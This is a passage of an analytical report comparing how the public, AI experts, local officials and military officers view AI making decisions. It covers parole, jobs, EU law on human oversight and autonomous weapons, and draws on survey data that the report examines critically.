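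The team emailed 8,000 developers, and the analysis covers only 448 of them. Another 412 replied but wrote nothing that the team could classify, and nobody knows what the developers who didn't reply would accept. Three AI models from different companies classified the answers by majority vote. Two researchers checked a sample of 67 developers' answers and agreed closely with the models' labels, so the labels are probably reliable.

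### Three comparisons with the public

Pew's study is the best of the comparisons, because both groups lived in the same country and answered the same questions at about the same time. Its surveys of 1,013 experts and 5,410 adults produced very different gaps depending on the subject:

| View, in 2024 | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
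| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

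AI experts and the public are 39 to 52 points apart on AI's benefits, but within four points on bias, inaccuracy and control. People who build or study AI are as worried about biased decisions as the people those decisions may one day affect. The harms that divide the two groups are lost jobs and lost human contact, which would follow even if AI worked perfectly.

Some of the public's lack of enthusiasm is uncertainty, as a third of American adults weren't sure whether AI would benefit or harm them. Among those with a clear view, 36% of the public and 84% of the experts expected to benefit, which is still a gap of 48 points.

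Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* also reports that experts were far more likely than the public to think they would one day trust AI with important decisions. This is the closest Pew came to a question about authority, and it shows that the groups differ on more than the economy. But the question was about people's own future trust. An expert who expects to trust AI eventually may be predicting how good it will become, and may want a human to decide until then.

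The mix of men and women accounts for some of the gap. Among Pew's unweighted experts, 63% of the men but 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country. If $m$ is the share of men, the percentage of all experts who are positive is

$$63m + 36(1-m).$$

The overall figure of 56% implies that about 74% of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, 49.5% of the experts would have been positive. Among the public, 17% were positive, so the gap would fall from 39 points to about 33.

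The public's 17% already comes from a roughly even mix of men and women, with 22% of men and 12% of women positive. The gap between experts and the public is 41 points among men and 24 among women. Women who work on AI are still three times as likely to be positive as women who don't. Reweighting removes only about a sixth of the overall gap.

Nonresponse can't easily explain the rest of the gap between experts and the public. About one in eight of the experts Pew contacted took part. For experts as a whole to be no more positive about AI than the public, only about 11% of those who didn't take part could have been positive, a smaller share than among the public.

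The University College London survey found a similar pattern with different people. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their 4,260 researchers with British adults whom the Office for National Statistics had surveyed. Both groups chose from the same list of possible harms, and both put disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime in the top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

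Researchers and the British public disagreed much more about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits at least balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers didn't think AI could have any positive effect on people's lives, but 36% of the public didn't.

That last comparison is slightly unfair. People who think AI has no possible benefits seldom spend years studying it, so the view is rare among researchers partly because of who chooses the job. Some of the 36% may also have picked the option because they couldn't think of a benefit. In the same British survey, only 28% said the risks outweigh the benefits, so at least some of the people who saw no positive effect didn't call AI harmful on balance.

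The results from Bao and colleagues fit this picture. About 62% of the AI scientists were either positive or saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 26% of the public. These two categories should include most of the people who see large benefits. The gap is much smaller for large risks, which about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public see, counting both the sceptics and the people who saw high risks and high benefits.

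In the German study, the experts differed from the public on every measure. On average across all 71 scenarios, they rated AI developments as more likely, more useful and less risky than the public did. But even the experts gave the scenarios a slightly negative value overall, −4 compared with the public's −20. The scenarios include AI destroying humanity and AI dividing society, so these averages are useful mainly for comparing the two groups and don't measure support for AI in general.

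### Facts or values

If researchers and the public want the same things but expect different results, good evidence about the results could bring them closer, but it won't if they want different things. The German data allow a rough test, because Brauner and colleagues measured people's views of the risks and benefits as well as whether they thought each development would be good or bad.

They fitted an equation that predicts how positively a person rates AI developments overall. On a scale from −1 to 1, with $R$ for perceived risk and $B$ for perceived benefit, it is

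$$\text{value} = -0.085 - 0.346R + 0.704B + 0.044P.$$

$P$ is 1 for a member of the public and 0 for an expert, which is the coding that reproduces both groups' averages. The experts' average value was 0.157 higher than the public's. Their average for benefit was 0.205 higher and their average for risk was 0.154 lower, so the equation gives:

- from the difference in perceived benefit, 0.205 × 0.704 = 0.144;
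- from the difference in perceived risk, 0.154 × 0.346 = 0.053.

Benefit therefore matters nearly three times as much as risk. The two amounts add up to 0.197, which is more than the whole gap. The term for the public offsets the excess, because a member of the public who saw the same risks and benefits as an expert would be slightly more positive (by 0.044) about AI.

The team also fitted a separate equation for each group. Putting the public's average risks and benefits into the experts' equation gives a value of −0.20, almost exactly what the public reported. Putting the experts' averages into the public's equation gives about zero, slightly above the experts' own −0.04. On these figures, experts who saw the same risks and benefits as the public would be just as negative about AI.

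The disagreement seems to be about facts, but it may also be about values, because "benefit" is only partly a fact. The questionnaire asked people to place each development between "useless" and "useful", and whether something is useful depends on what you want. A system that clears the parole backlog in a week is very useful to someone who cares about cost and much less useful to someone who thinks each prisoner deserves a hearing, even if they agree on everything the system does.

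People may also decide first whether they like an idea and rate its benefits to match, and the equation can't show which judgment came first. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people may adjust their views of risk and benefit to avoid mixed feelings. The correlation between benefit and value was 0.87 among the public and 0.71 among experts, where 1 would mean that one rating perfectly predicted the other. Correlations that high could also mean that people reason carefully from benefits to value, or that the two questions measure the same thing.

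The ratings of likelihood are better evidence, since whether something will happen is a question of fact. The experts and the public both strongly disliked the scenario in which humans can no longer control AI, rating its value at −51 and −46 respectively. But the experts thought it unlikely (−24), while the public thought it more likely than not (+18).

The same is true across the 71 scenarios. The two groups' ratings of value had a correlation of 0.86, and their ratings of likelihood 0.73, so they agree more about which futures would be good than about which will happen. The experts were generally more positive, though, a difference that correlations don't measure.

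The two groups may also weigh risks differently, which would be closer to a difference in values, but the evidence is weak. When the team compared people, a given increase in perceived risk lowered the public's rating of AI almost twice as much as the experts'. But when they compared scenarios, using each group's average ratings, risk counted about equally for both. A real difference in how much the public minds risk should show up in both analyses.

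These figures come from the August 2025 preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026, and its full title still refers to divergent views on risk, benefit and value.

Jobs are the clearest case of experts and the public expecting much the same thing but judging it differently. Both groups thought AI would probably destroy many jobs, and the experts thought it slightly more likely (+57 against +46). They rated the risk almost the same, at +46 and +49. But the public thought this would be bad (−34), while the experts were neutral (+3).

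The experts may expect new jobs to replace the old ones, which would be another disagreement about facts. Pew's results partly support this, since 39% of its experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs overall, compared with 64% of the public. The experts may also expect other people to bear the losses. In the German study, they saw little risk in the scenario where AI threatens their own professional future (−13), while the public saw some (+15). Better forecasts of total employment wouldn't remove that difference, because the experts would still expect their own jobs to be safer.

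The scenario in which AI decides about our death is also unusual because the experts rated it slightly worse than the public did, even though they saw less risk in it and thought it less useless. Given those two differences, the equation predicts that the experts would rate it more favourably. With so few experts per scenario, this could be chance, but it would also be expected if some of them think a machine shouldn't make such a decision, however well it does the job.

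## What officials accept, in surveys and in the rules they write

Officials sort uses of AI much as the public does. American local officials liked AI that helps plan for disasters and disliked AI in sentencing. Officials can also turn their opinions into rules. The EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, will require that people can step in when AI is used for many consequential decisions, but it seldom requires a person to make those decisions.

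### Services, mistakes and appeals

Officials' first argument for AI is that a city has to answer emergency calls, prepare for floods and process benefit claims whether or not it can hire enough staff. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that AI would bring large gains within a decade, and mentioned health research and productivity. The MP Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

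Officials also have to answer for mistakes. If a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, the claimant complains to the office, not the software company. An official who can't explain the decision is in a bad position, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff did.

People also need to be able to challenge a decision. This is the most concrete reason for regulation in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law. The guide says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring or in a claim for public benefits. Better accuracy doesn't remove this problem, because even if a system is right 99 times in 100, the person it gets wrong still needs a way to show the mistake.

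How an official weighs these duties depends on the task. The same council member might vote to restrict facial recognition, approve a contract for software that ranks job applicants, and use a chatbot to summarise planning papers. When she writes a rule, she has to consider the most careless organisation it will cover, but when she buys software, she knows who will use it and how long the backlog is. Her answer to a survey may depend on which of these situations the question brings to mind.

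There is some evidence that officials answer with their communities in mind. Horowitz and Kahn found that officials in the ten states that make the most cars were less supportive of autonomous vehicles than officials elsewhere. But they found no similar pattern in support for autonomous surgery among officials in places where hospitals employ many people.

### American local officials in 2020

Horowitz and Kahn asked 690 local officials about particular uses of AI, including one close to parole decisions. They ran the survey two years before ChatGPT was released, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The table shows net support, the percentage of officials who supported a use minus the percentage who opposed it.

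| Use of AI | Net support, October 2020 |
|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45 |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 |
| Surveillance of criminal suspects | +20 |
| Responding to 911 calls | +18 |
| Use of military force | −12 |
| Choosing and promoting local officials | −25 |
| Monitoring the whole population for illegal behaviour | −27 |
| Decisions about prison sentences | −32 |

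Among these officials, opponents of using AI in decisions about prison sentences outnumbered supporters by 32 points. This net figure doesn't show how many were undecided, but it means that at most 34% were supporters. Similarly, in the 2026 Rutgers survey, at most about a third of the public would let AI assist with parole decisions or make the final decision. The two surveys are six years apart and worded differently, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

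Horowitz and Kahn didn't say whether the AI would advise or replace the judge. An official who wanted software to advise and a person to decide couldn't say so. The −32 shows that sentencing was unpopular compared with other uses, but not which of the four levels of human control officials would have chosen.

The officials' support also depended on whom the AI would affect. Support for surveillance of criminal suspects was 47 points higher than for monitoring everyone, though the technology could be the same. They disliked AI that would choose and promote local officials almost as much as AI in sentencing. Horowitz and Kahn don't find this surprising, since bureaucracies tend to protect themselves. The officials could also sincerely object to AI in hiring, as many members of the public do.

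Officials answered separate questions about autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.14 for vehicles and 2.96 for surgery. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that officials were mildly positive about vehicles and slightly below neutral on surgery. However, their paper describes 1 as "strongly support" and 5 as "strongly oppose", which would reverse both conclusions.

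The description is probably a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn treat higher numbers as more support throughout the analysis, and their other findings make sense only on that reading. *Adopting AI* (2023), by Horowitz, Kahn and two colleagues, reports a survey of the American public that used a scale on which higher numbers meant more support. Both averages for the officials were close to the midpoint of 3, so the officials as a group were nearly neutral whichever way their scale ran. The problem doesn't affect the net support figures, which come from other questions with their own answer labels.

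The officials worried more about the safety of autonomous vehicles than of autonomous surgery, even though they supported the vehicles more. Horowitz and Kahn suggest this is because a crash can hurt bystanders as well as passengers, while a failed operation harms only the patient. In their own words, officials most often explained their views on vehicles by mentioning safety, effects on society and technical reliability. For surgery, they most often mentioned human values, and objections of that kind are harder to answer with accident statistics.

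Horowitz and Kahn also asked whether the officials would ride in a self-driving car themselves. About half gave answers that matched their view of the policy, 39% supported the policy more than they were willing to ride, and 10% were more willing to ride than to support the policy. Officials may answer honestly about riding but overstate their support for the policy, or they may try to be open-minded as regulators about a technology they personally don't trust yet. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because an official can reasonably allow something she wouldn't choose for herself.

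More respondents opposed than supported using AI to choose and promote local officials, a use that would affect those officials directly. The same kind of question would not work for parole, which does not affect officials directly.

Officials who said they used AI more were also more supportive of it. Horowitz and Kahn measured use on a scale from 0 to 3. This included AI at home and at work, and music and film services that recommend what to play next. Other things being equal, an official at the top of the scale was about 0.7 points more supportive of autonomous vehicles than one at the bottom, and 0.5 points more supportive of autonomous surgery. It is unclear whether using AI increases support for it, since people who like AI are more likely to use it.

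In Horowitz and Kahn's results table, concern about biased algorithms had a statistically clear link with officials' support for AI in all nine of the other uses, and the choice between privacy and information gathering had a clear link in eight. Experience with AI, such as film recommendations, had a clear link in only five, and sentencing wasn't one of them. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that experience is the most consistent driver of support across the nine uses.

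In the public survey, Horowitz and colleagues questioned about 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 around the November 2020 election, weeks after the survey of officials. As in the survey of officials, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles and surgery. The averages from the two surveys aren't comparable, even though both covered the same country and the same two technologies, because the public answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option.

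### More support for regulation after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, and found that support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. That rise is too large to be due to chance, which could account for only about six points in samples of this size. The Swiss public moved in a similar direction over roughly the same period, with the share of "human only" answers rising by eight points.

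Officials can want more regulation without supporting AI less. A council might want rules so that it can buy software without having to judge for itself whether the software is safe. This would make sense for many of these officials, because slightly more than half (the paper gives both 52% and 54%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

Across both survey years, 55% of officials agreed that stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions would benefit the United States. About 65% supported AI regulation in general over the same two years, though support was 74% in 2023 alone. The gap of about ten points may not mean that officials were less worried about courts than about AI in general, because the two questions differ in more than their subject.

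The 55% is also less precise than the full sample suggests. Each official saw only five of the 15 proposed policies, so about 340 people would have answered the question about courts. The margin of error is therefore about five points, which makes the result barely distinguishable from an even split.

### People who work in government

Besides elected councillors, a decision to use AI would affect city managers and their staff, who would have to run the systems. Several recent surveys have reached them. In April and May 2024 ICMA, an American association of local government managers, received 635 responses about AI in local services, mostly from chief administrators and their deputies. Another survey, by MissionSquare Research Institute, covered 2,000 public employees. Nearly half already used AI tools at work, although their attitudes to AI varied widely, as ICMA also reported.

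These surveys are mainly about adoption. Stanford University researchers ask public-sector workers about their use of AI, its effect on their productivity, its limitations, investment, training and security. *Adoption and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper from April 2026, uses a survey of local governments to compare the motives for adopting AI with the barriers to it. These questions don't cover whether software should be allowed to make decisions such as refusing someone's benefits.

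None of the officials in these surveys were asked the question Rutgers asked the public, whether AI should make the final call, assist or stay out. The surveys also don't single out judges or parole board members. This evidence doesn't directly support a claim that officials want more or less human control than the public.

High use of AI at work is poor evidence of what employees think it should be allowed to decide. An employee who drafts letters with a chatbot accepts AI help with a task she can check in a minute, but she may still oppose software that decides who gets housing. Similarly, the software developers at Microsoft accepted far more AI autonomy in testing than in mentoring.

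### What European law requires

Laws are also evidence of what officials accept. The EU's AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk, bans some and sets conditions for high-risk ones. According to the European Commission, the high-risk group includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants. American pollsters have also asked the public about decisions in hiring, education and credit. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

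The EU's AI Act bans some software that predicts crime and classes other kinds as high-risk. It prohibits predictions that someone will commit an offence based only on profiling or personality traits, but lets AI support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. A European parole board could therefore use some kinds of software but not others, and would have to treat whatever it used as high-risk.

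Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, a guide for companies, summarises what an overseer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor how it runs;
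- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- intervene or stop the system.

A system could meet these requirements and still make the decisions. If software refuses a loan and a bank employee has the power to reverse the refusal, the software makes the decision and a human oversees it. The Act would also allow a system that only advises the employee. It sets a minimum level of human control, and the organisations that build and use the software choose whether to go beyond it.

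Article 14 also sets a lower minimum than Swiss respondents had in mind. Baumann and colleagues described oversight as a person checking each decision, whereas Article 14 requires only that people can oversee the system effectively. Under the article, how closely they must watch depends on the risks, the context and the system's "level of autonomy". A person might check every parole recommendation but only a sample of routine loan decisions.

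Legislators demanded more in one case. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely, for instance by their face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. So the legislators knew how to require human approval and chose not to require it for loans or hiring.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

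Much depends on how courts interpret the word "solely". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the score. The court rejected the argument that the agency's software only calculates a score and the bank makes the decision. On this view, putting a person at the end of the process makes little difference if that person nearly always does what the score suggests.

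A separate EU directive on data in criminal justice covers parole. It prohibits solely automated decisions that seriously harm someone unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. A country could in principle let software decide parole and have a person review only the cases that prisoners contest. Nobody would check the other decisions, so there would be less human control than in the Swiss survey's "AI decision with human oversight". This arrangement would also not help victims who object to a release, because the right to human intervention belongs to the prisoner.

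### A later start for Article 14

Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first deadline.

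*AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists late technical standards among the official reasons for the delay. A company that follows the standards can presume it complies with the law, so without them it has to work out for itself what effective oversight means. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

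The delay is weak evidence of whether officials still believe in human oversight, because they postponed the requirement rather than dropping it. It also didn't satisfy critics who think the Act is too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

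### Whether a rule reveals what its authors prefer

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, because they consider choices more reliable than survey answers. A vote for a law has real consequences, so we should be able to learn something from it that we can't learn from a questionnaire. But it is difficult to infer one official's preferences from a law, because nobody chooses a law alone.

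The Digital Omnibus shows how much bargaining goes into the rules. The European Parliament (2026) adopted one set of amendments in March and replaced them in June with a text it had agreed with national governments. A working document for the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects suggestions and comments from 21 countries on a single draft. If one side wanted a person to approve every loan refusal and the other wanted no rule, they might settle on a power to override the software, which neither side thought best.

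An agreement shows that both sides preferred it to the alternative. For the original Act, the alternative was no AI Act. For the 2026 amendment, it was high-risk rules taking effect in August without most of the standards. So we can conclude that Parliament and the governments preferred some required oversight to none, and later rules to rules without standards. The agreements don't show that they think AI decisions with human oversight are better than human decisions with AI advice.

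Rules can be stricter or looser than the private views of the people who write them. A minister who trusts the software in her own department may still vote for strict oversight because the rule also covers other departments, which might buy something worse. Another minister might want to keep AI out of parole decisions altogether but vote for oversight because a ban has no chance of passing.

Officials may also be following public opinion, or leading it. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public takes its cues from officials more often than the reverse, because most people can't follow every policy issue. If that holds for AI, a law that matches public opinion might have helped shape that opinion, so the match wouldn't prove that officials had listened to the public.

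### The British call for human control

A declaration by one politician avoids some of these problems, since it doesn't need approval from 27 governments. On 30 November 2026, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and is kept from people who would misuse it.

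Burnham was mainly talking about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had just warned him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though this remained highly uncertain. He also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He was worried about losing control of powerful systems and about attacks on public services, and he proposed nothing specific on parole, hiring or loans.

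Even read literally, the first principle doesn't settle whether AI should make those decisions. If people can tell when parole software goes wrong and can step in, they have control in Burnham's sense, even though the software decides each case. Officials could also support the principle if they want AI kept out of parole or want a person to approve every release.

The declaration also binds nobody yet. It was an opening position for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Keeping AI under human control is popular, at least in the United States, as the AP-NORC poll found. Burnham may well believe what he said, but a politician who didn't would also have had good reason to say it.

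## Lethal force: a decision on which all three groups have been asked

Surveys have asked the public, military officers and AI researchers about machines that kill, so lethal force is one of the few decisions on which all three can be compared. Each group is warier of weapons that kill without a person's approval than of most other military AI. But the groups answered different questions. The public said whether such weapons were appropriate, officers said how much they would trust them, and researchers said whether their colleagues should build them.

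### Six military uses in nine countries

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 adults in nine countries about six military uses of AI. The polling company Ipsos recruited them from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and region, and questioned them between late January and early March 2026. Three of the uses involve lethal force and three don't. Within each set of three, the researchers intended each use to give the machine more autonomy than the one before.

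People rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The midpoint is therefore 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5.

| Country | Find supply routes in satellite images | Recommend evacuation routes | Control drones that jam enemy communications | Identify targets for air strikes | Suggest attacks during combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention |
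|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
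| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

In every country, people rated the weapon that acts alone lowest, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. The differences between countries are less certain than the ranking of the uses, because statistical checks suggest that people in different countries use the scale somewhat differently. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries.

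On average, the rating was 0.42 points lower when the machine destroyed enemy units unaided than when it suggested attacks. Among the non-lethal uses, the rating was only 0.06 points lower for controlling jamming drones than for recommending evacuation routes. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that removing the human matters most when the machine uses lethal force.

That may well be true, but the survey can't establish it, because it has only one question for each combination of lethality and autonomy, and each question is about a different task. A machine that destroys enemy units differs from one that only suggests an attack in more than the amount of human control, because it also does the killing. To measure the effect of control, the team would have needed to describe the same weapon several times and change only who decides.

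The survey's lethal items also omit one of the four levels of human control, in which a weapon fires by default unless a person stops it. A machine that identifies targets or suggests attacks is assisting a human decision, and one that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" is AI only. Some air-defence systems can already fire by default, so armies could use some evidence about public opinion on this level.

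The survey's only autonomous weapon is a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon to meet more principled opposition. People may more readily tolerate a machine that shoots at attackers than one that searches for targets.

The averages probably overstate support a little because they leave out respondents who rated none of the six uses, and people who object to autonomous weapons on principle were more likely than others to do this. About 12% of respondents rated none, mostly because they felt unable to judge. "Cannot assess" was a much more common answer in France (28.5%) than in China (6.6%).

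### A principle that people hold narrowly

The same respondents rated their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Americans averaged 6.05 out of 7, yet they gave the autonomous defence system 4.31, slightly on the side of appropriate. Respondents in Taiwan averaged 5.36 on the statement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable and 5.06 on the appropriateness of the defence system, so many of them probably agreed with both.

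The two answers may be consistent. Some people may have pictured the defence system shooting down a drone with nobody on board, or thought that the commander who switches it on is in control. People also readily agree with a principle when nothing in the question suggests a drawback. But a campaigner could accurately quote the first answer and an arms manufacturer the second, even though the same people gave both.

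Jungherr and colleagues also found that opposition to autonomous weapons mostly doesn't spread to other military AI. People who objected on principle rated the autonomous weapon lower than other people did, but their average rating of all six uses was about the same as everyone else's.

General views of AI mattered much more. The team compared people who were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) apart on one attitude but alike on the others. Those more opposed to autonomous weapons on principle rated the defence system 0.17 points lower, while those who saw more benefits in AI for society rated it 0.74 points higher. The questions about benefits covered economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters, and threats to humanity, and none mentioned weapons. In the German study of experts and the public, perceived benefit was also the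 best predictor of how people judged AI.

People who were readier to accept the use of military force were also more supportive. This attitude had a clear effect, though a smaller one than belief in AI's benefits.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to the team's prediction. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people fear AI because it is powerful, and therefore want their own country to have it before its enemies do. Another possible explanation is that some respondents pick high numbers whatever the statement, which would also explain why people with more confidence in international rules were unexpectedly supportive.

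### Trust and blame when the machine has more control

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public. The experiments varied an AI system's autonomy and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blame a drone operator when a mistake kills civilians.

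People thought the system was about equally reliable whether a human or a machine was in control. But more machine autonomy reduced interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another. This suggests that unease about autonomous weapons isn't mainly a fear of malfunction.

People also blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous. That is fair, because the operator can hardly be held responsible for a target he didn't choose. But it is a problem for anyone who wants a person held responsible for every death, because nobody will be unless the blame shifts to a commander or a manufacturer.

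Zwald and colleagues relate their results to the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that appeals to the public conscience. Campaigners have cited it as a basis for banning autonomous weapons. The nine-country survey only modestly supports their case, because a weapon that the public in most of the countries rates near or above the midpoint doesn't obviously offend the public conscience. Experiments such as *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* vary the information given about a weapon to examine how firm the objections are.

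### What makes officers trust a system

Military officers may have to use these systems, and their soldiers' lives may depend on them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many of the country's future generals and admirals. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) says that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers. They were a convenience sample, so they don't represent the whole American military.

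Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that US Army forces use in a large war against an equally strong enemy. A computer program randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, such as how precise the technology was, who controlled it and how many civilians died. Because the combinations were random, Lushenko could estimate the effect of each feature separately. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

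| Feature of the system | Officers' average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| International oversight | 0.67 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 |
| Oversight by the United States | 0.66 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Saves the fewest soldiers | 0.58 |
| Kills the most civilians | 0.47 |

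Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared control, or about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Going from the fewest civilian deaths to the most lowered it by 0.31, more than three times as much. This comparison depends partly on the range of deaths described, which went above a thousand in the worst cases.

Autonomy affected officers' trust more when the system's job was to kill. When Lushenko analysed autonomy and purpose together, he found a clear loss of trust in fully autonomous systems that carry out strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". But the officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase their trust.

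International oversight raised trust by 0.09 compared with no oversight. Trust didn't clearly depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China and Russia had it too. Fear of rivals could still drive support for military AI, since an officer could want a weapon because China has one and still not trust it.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve systems they don't trust, which he considers a serious problem. A comment from an officer in the war-college experiment suggests how this happens. The officer would never fully trust AI, but had to weigh that against AI being a big part of the future. Low trust among officers is therefore weak evidence that they would refuse to use a weapon.

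Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about decisions at the highest level, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But it described equipment that forces use in a war, and his 2024 summary of it is about trust on the battlefield. The results are better evidence about which weapons the officers would trust than about whether they would take a machine's advice on going to war.

In November 2023, Lushenko repeated the experiment with nearly 500 American university students who were training to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission. The students may belong to a more trusting generation, or they may not yet have seen equipment fail when it mattered. Only a survey that followed them through their careers could distinguish between these explanations. Lushenko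 also mentions earlier research on Australian and Korean soldiers, but it mostly described their attitudes without testing what causes them.

### Following a machine's advice when it is wrong

American officials say a human is in charge of lethal force, but the Pentagon's written policy is looser. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

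AI has also made targeting much faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a team of 20 using the Maven Smart System, software that helps American forces find targets, did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. American commanders reportedly relied heavily on the system in the 2026 war against Iran. The people in charge may be approving targets much faster than they can check them.

The danger is automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for it in May 2025 among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. Everyone in the comparison had some university education, and nearly all were 25 or younger.

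Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

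To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. In rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. When the researchers looked only at rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusted for factors such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated the rates at 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

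The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's mistakes may have been sensible decisions that turned out badly. But adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain it.

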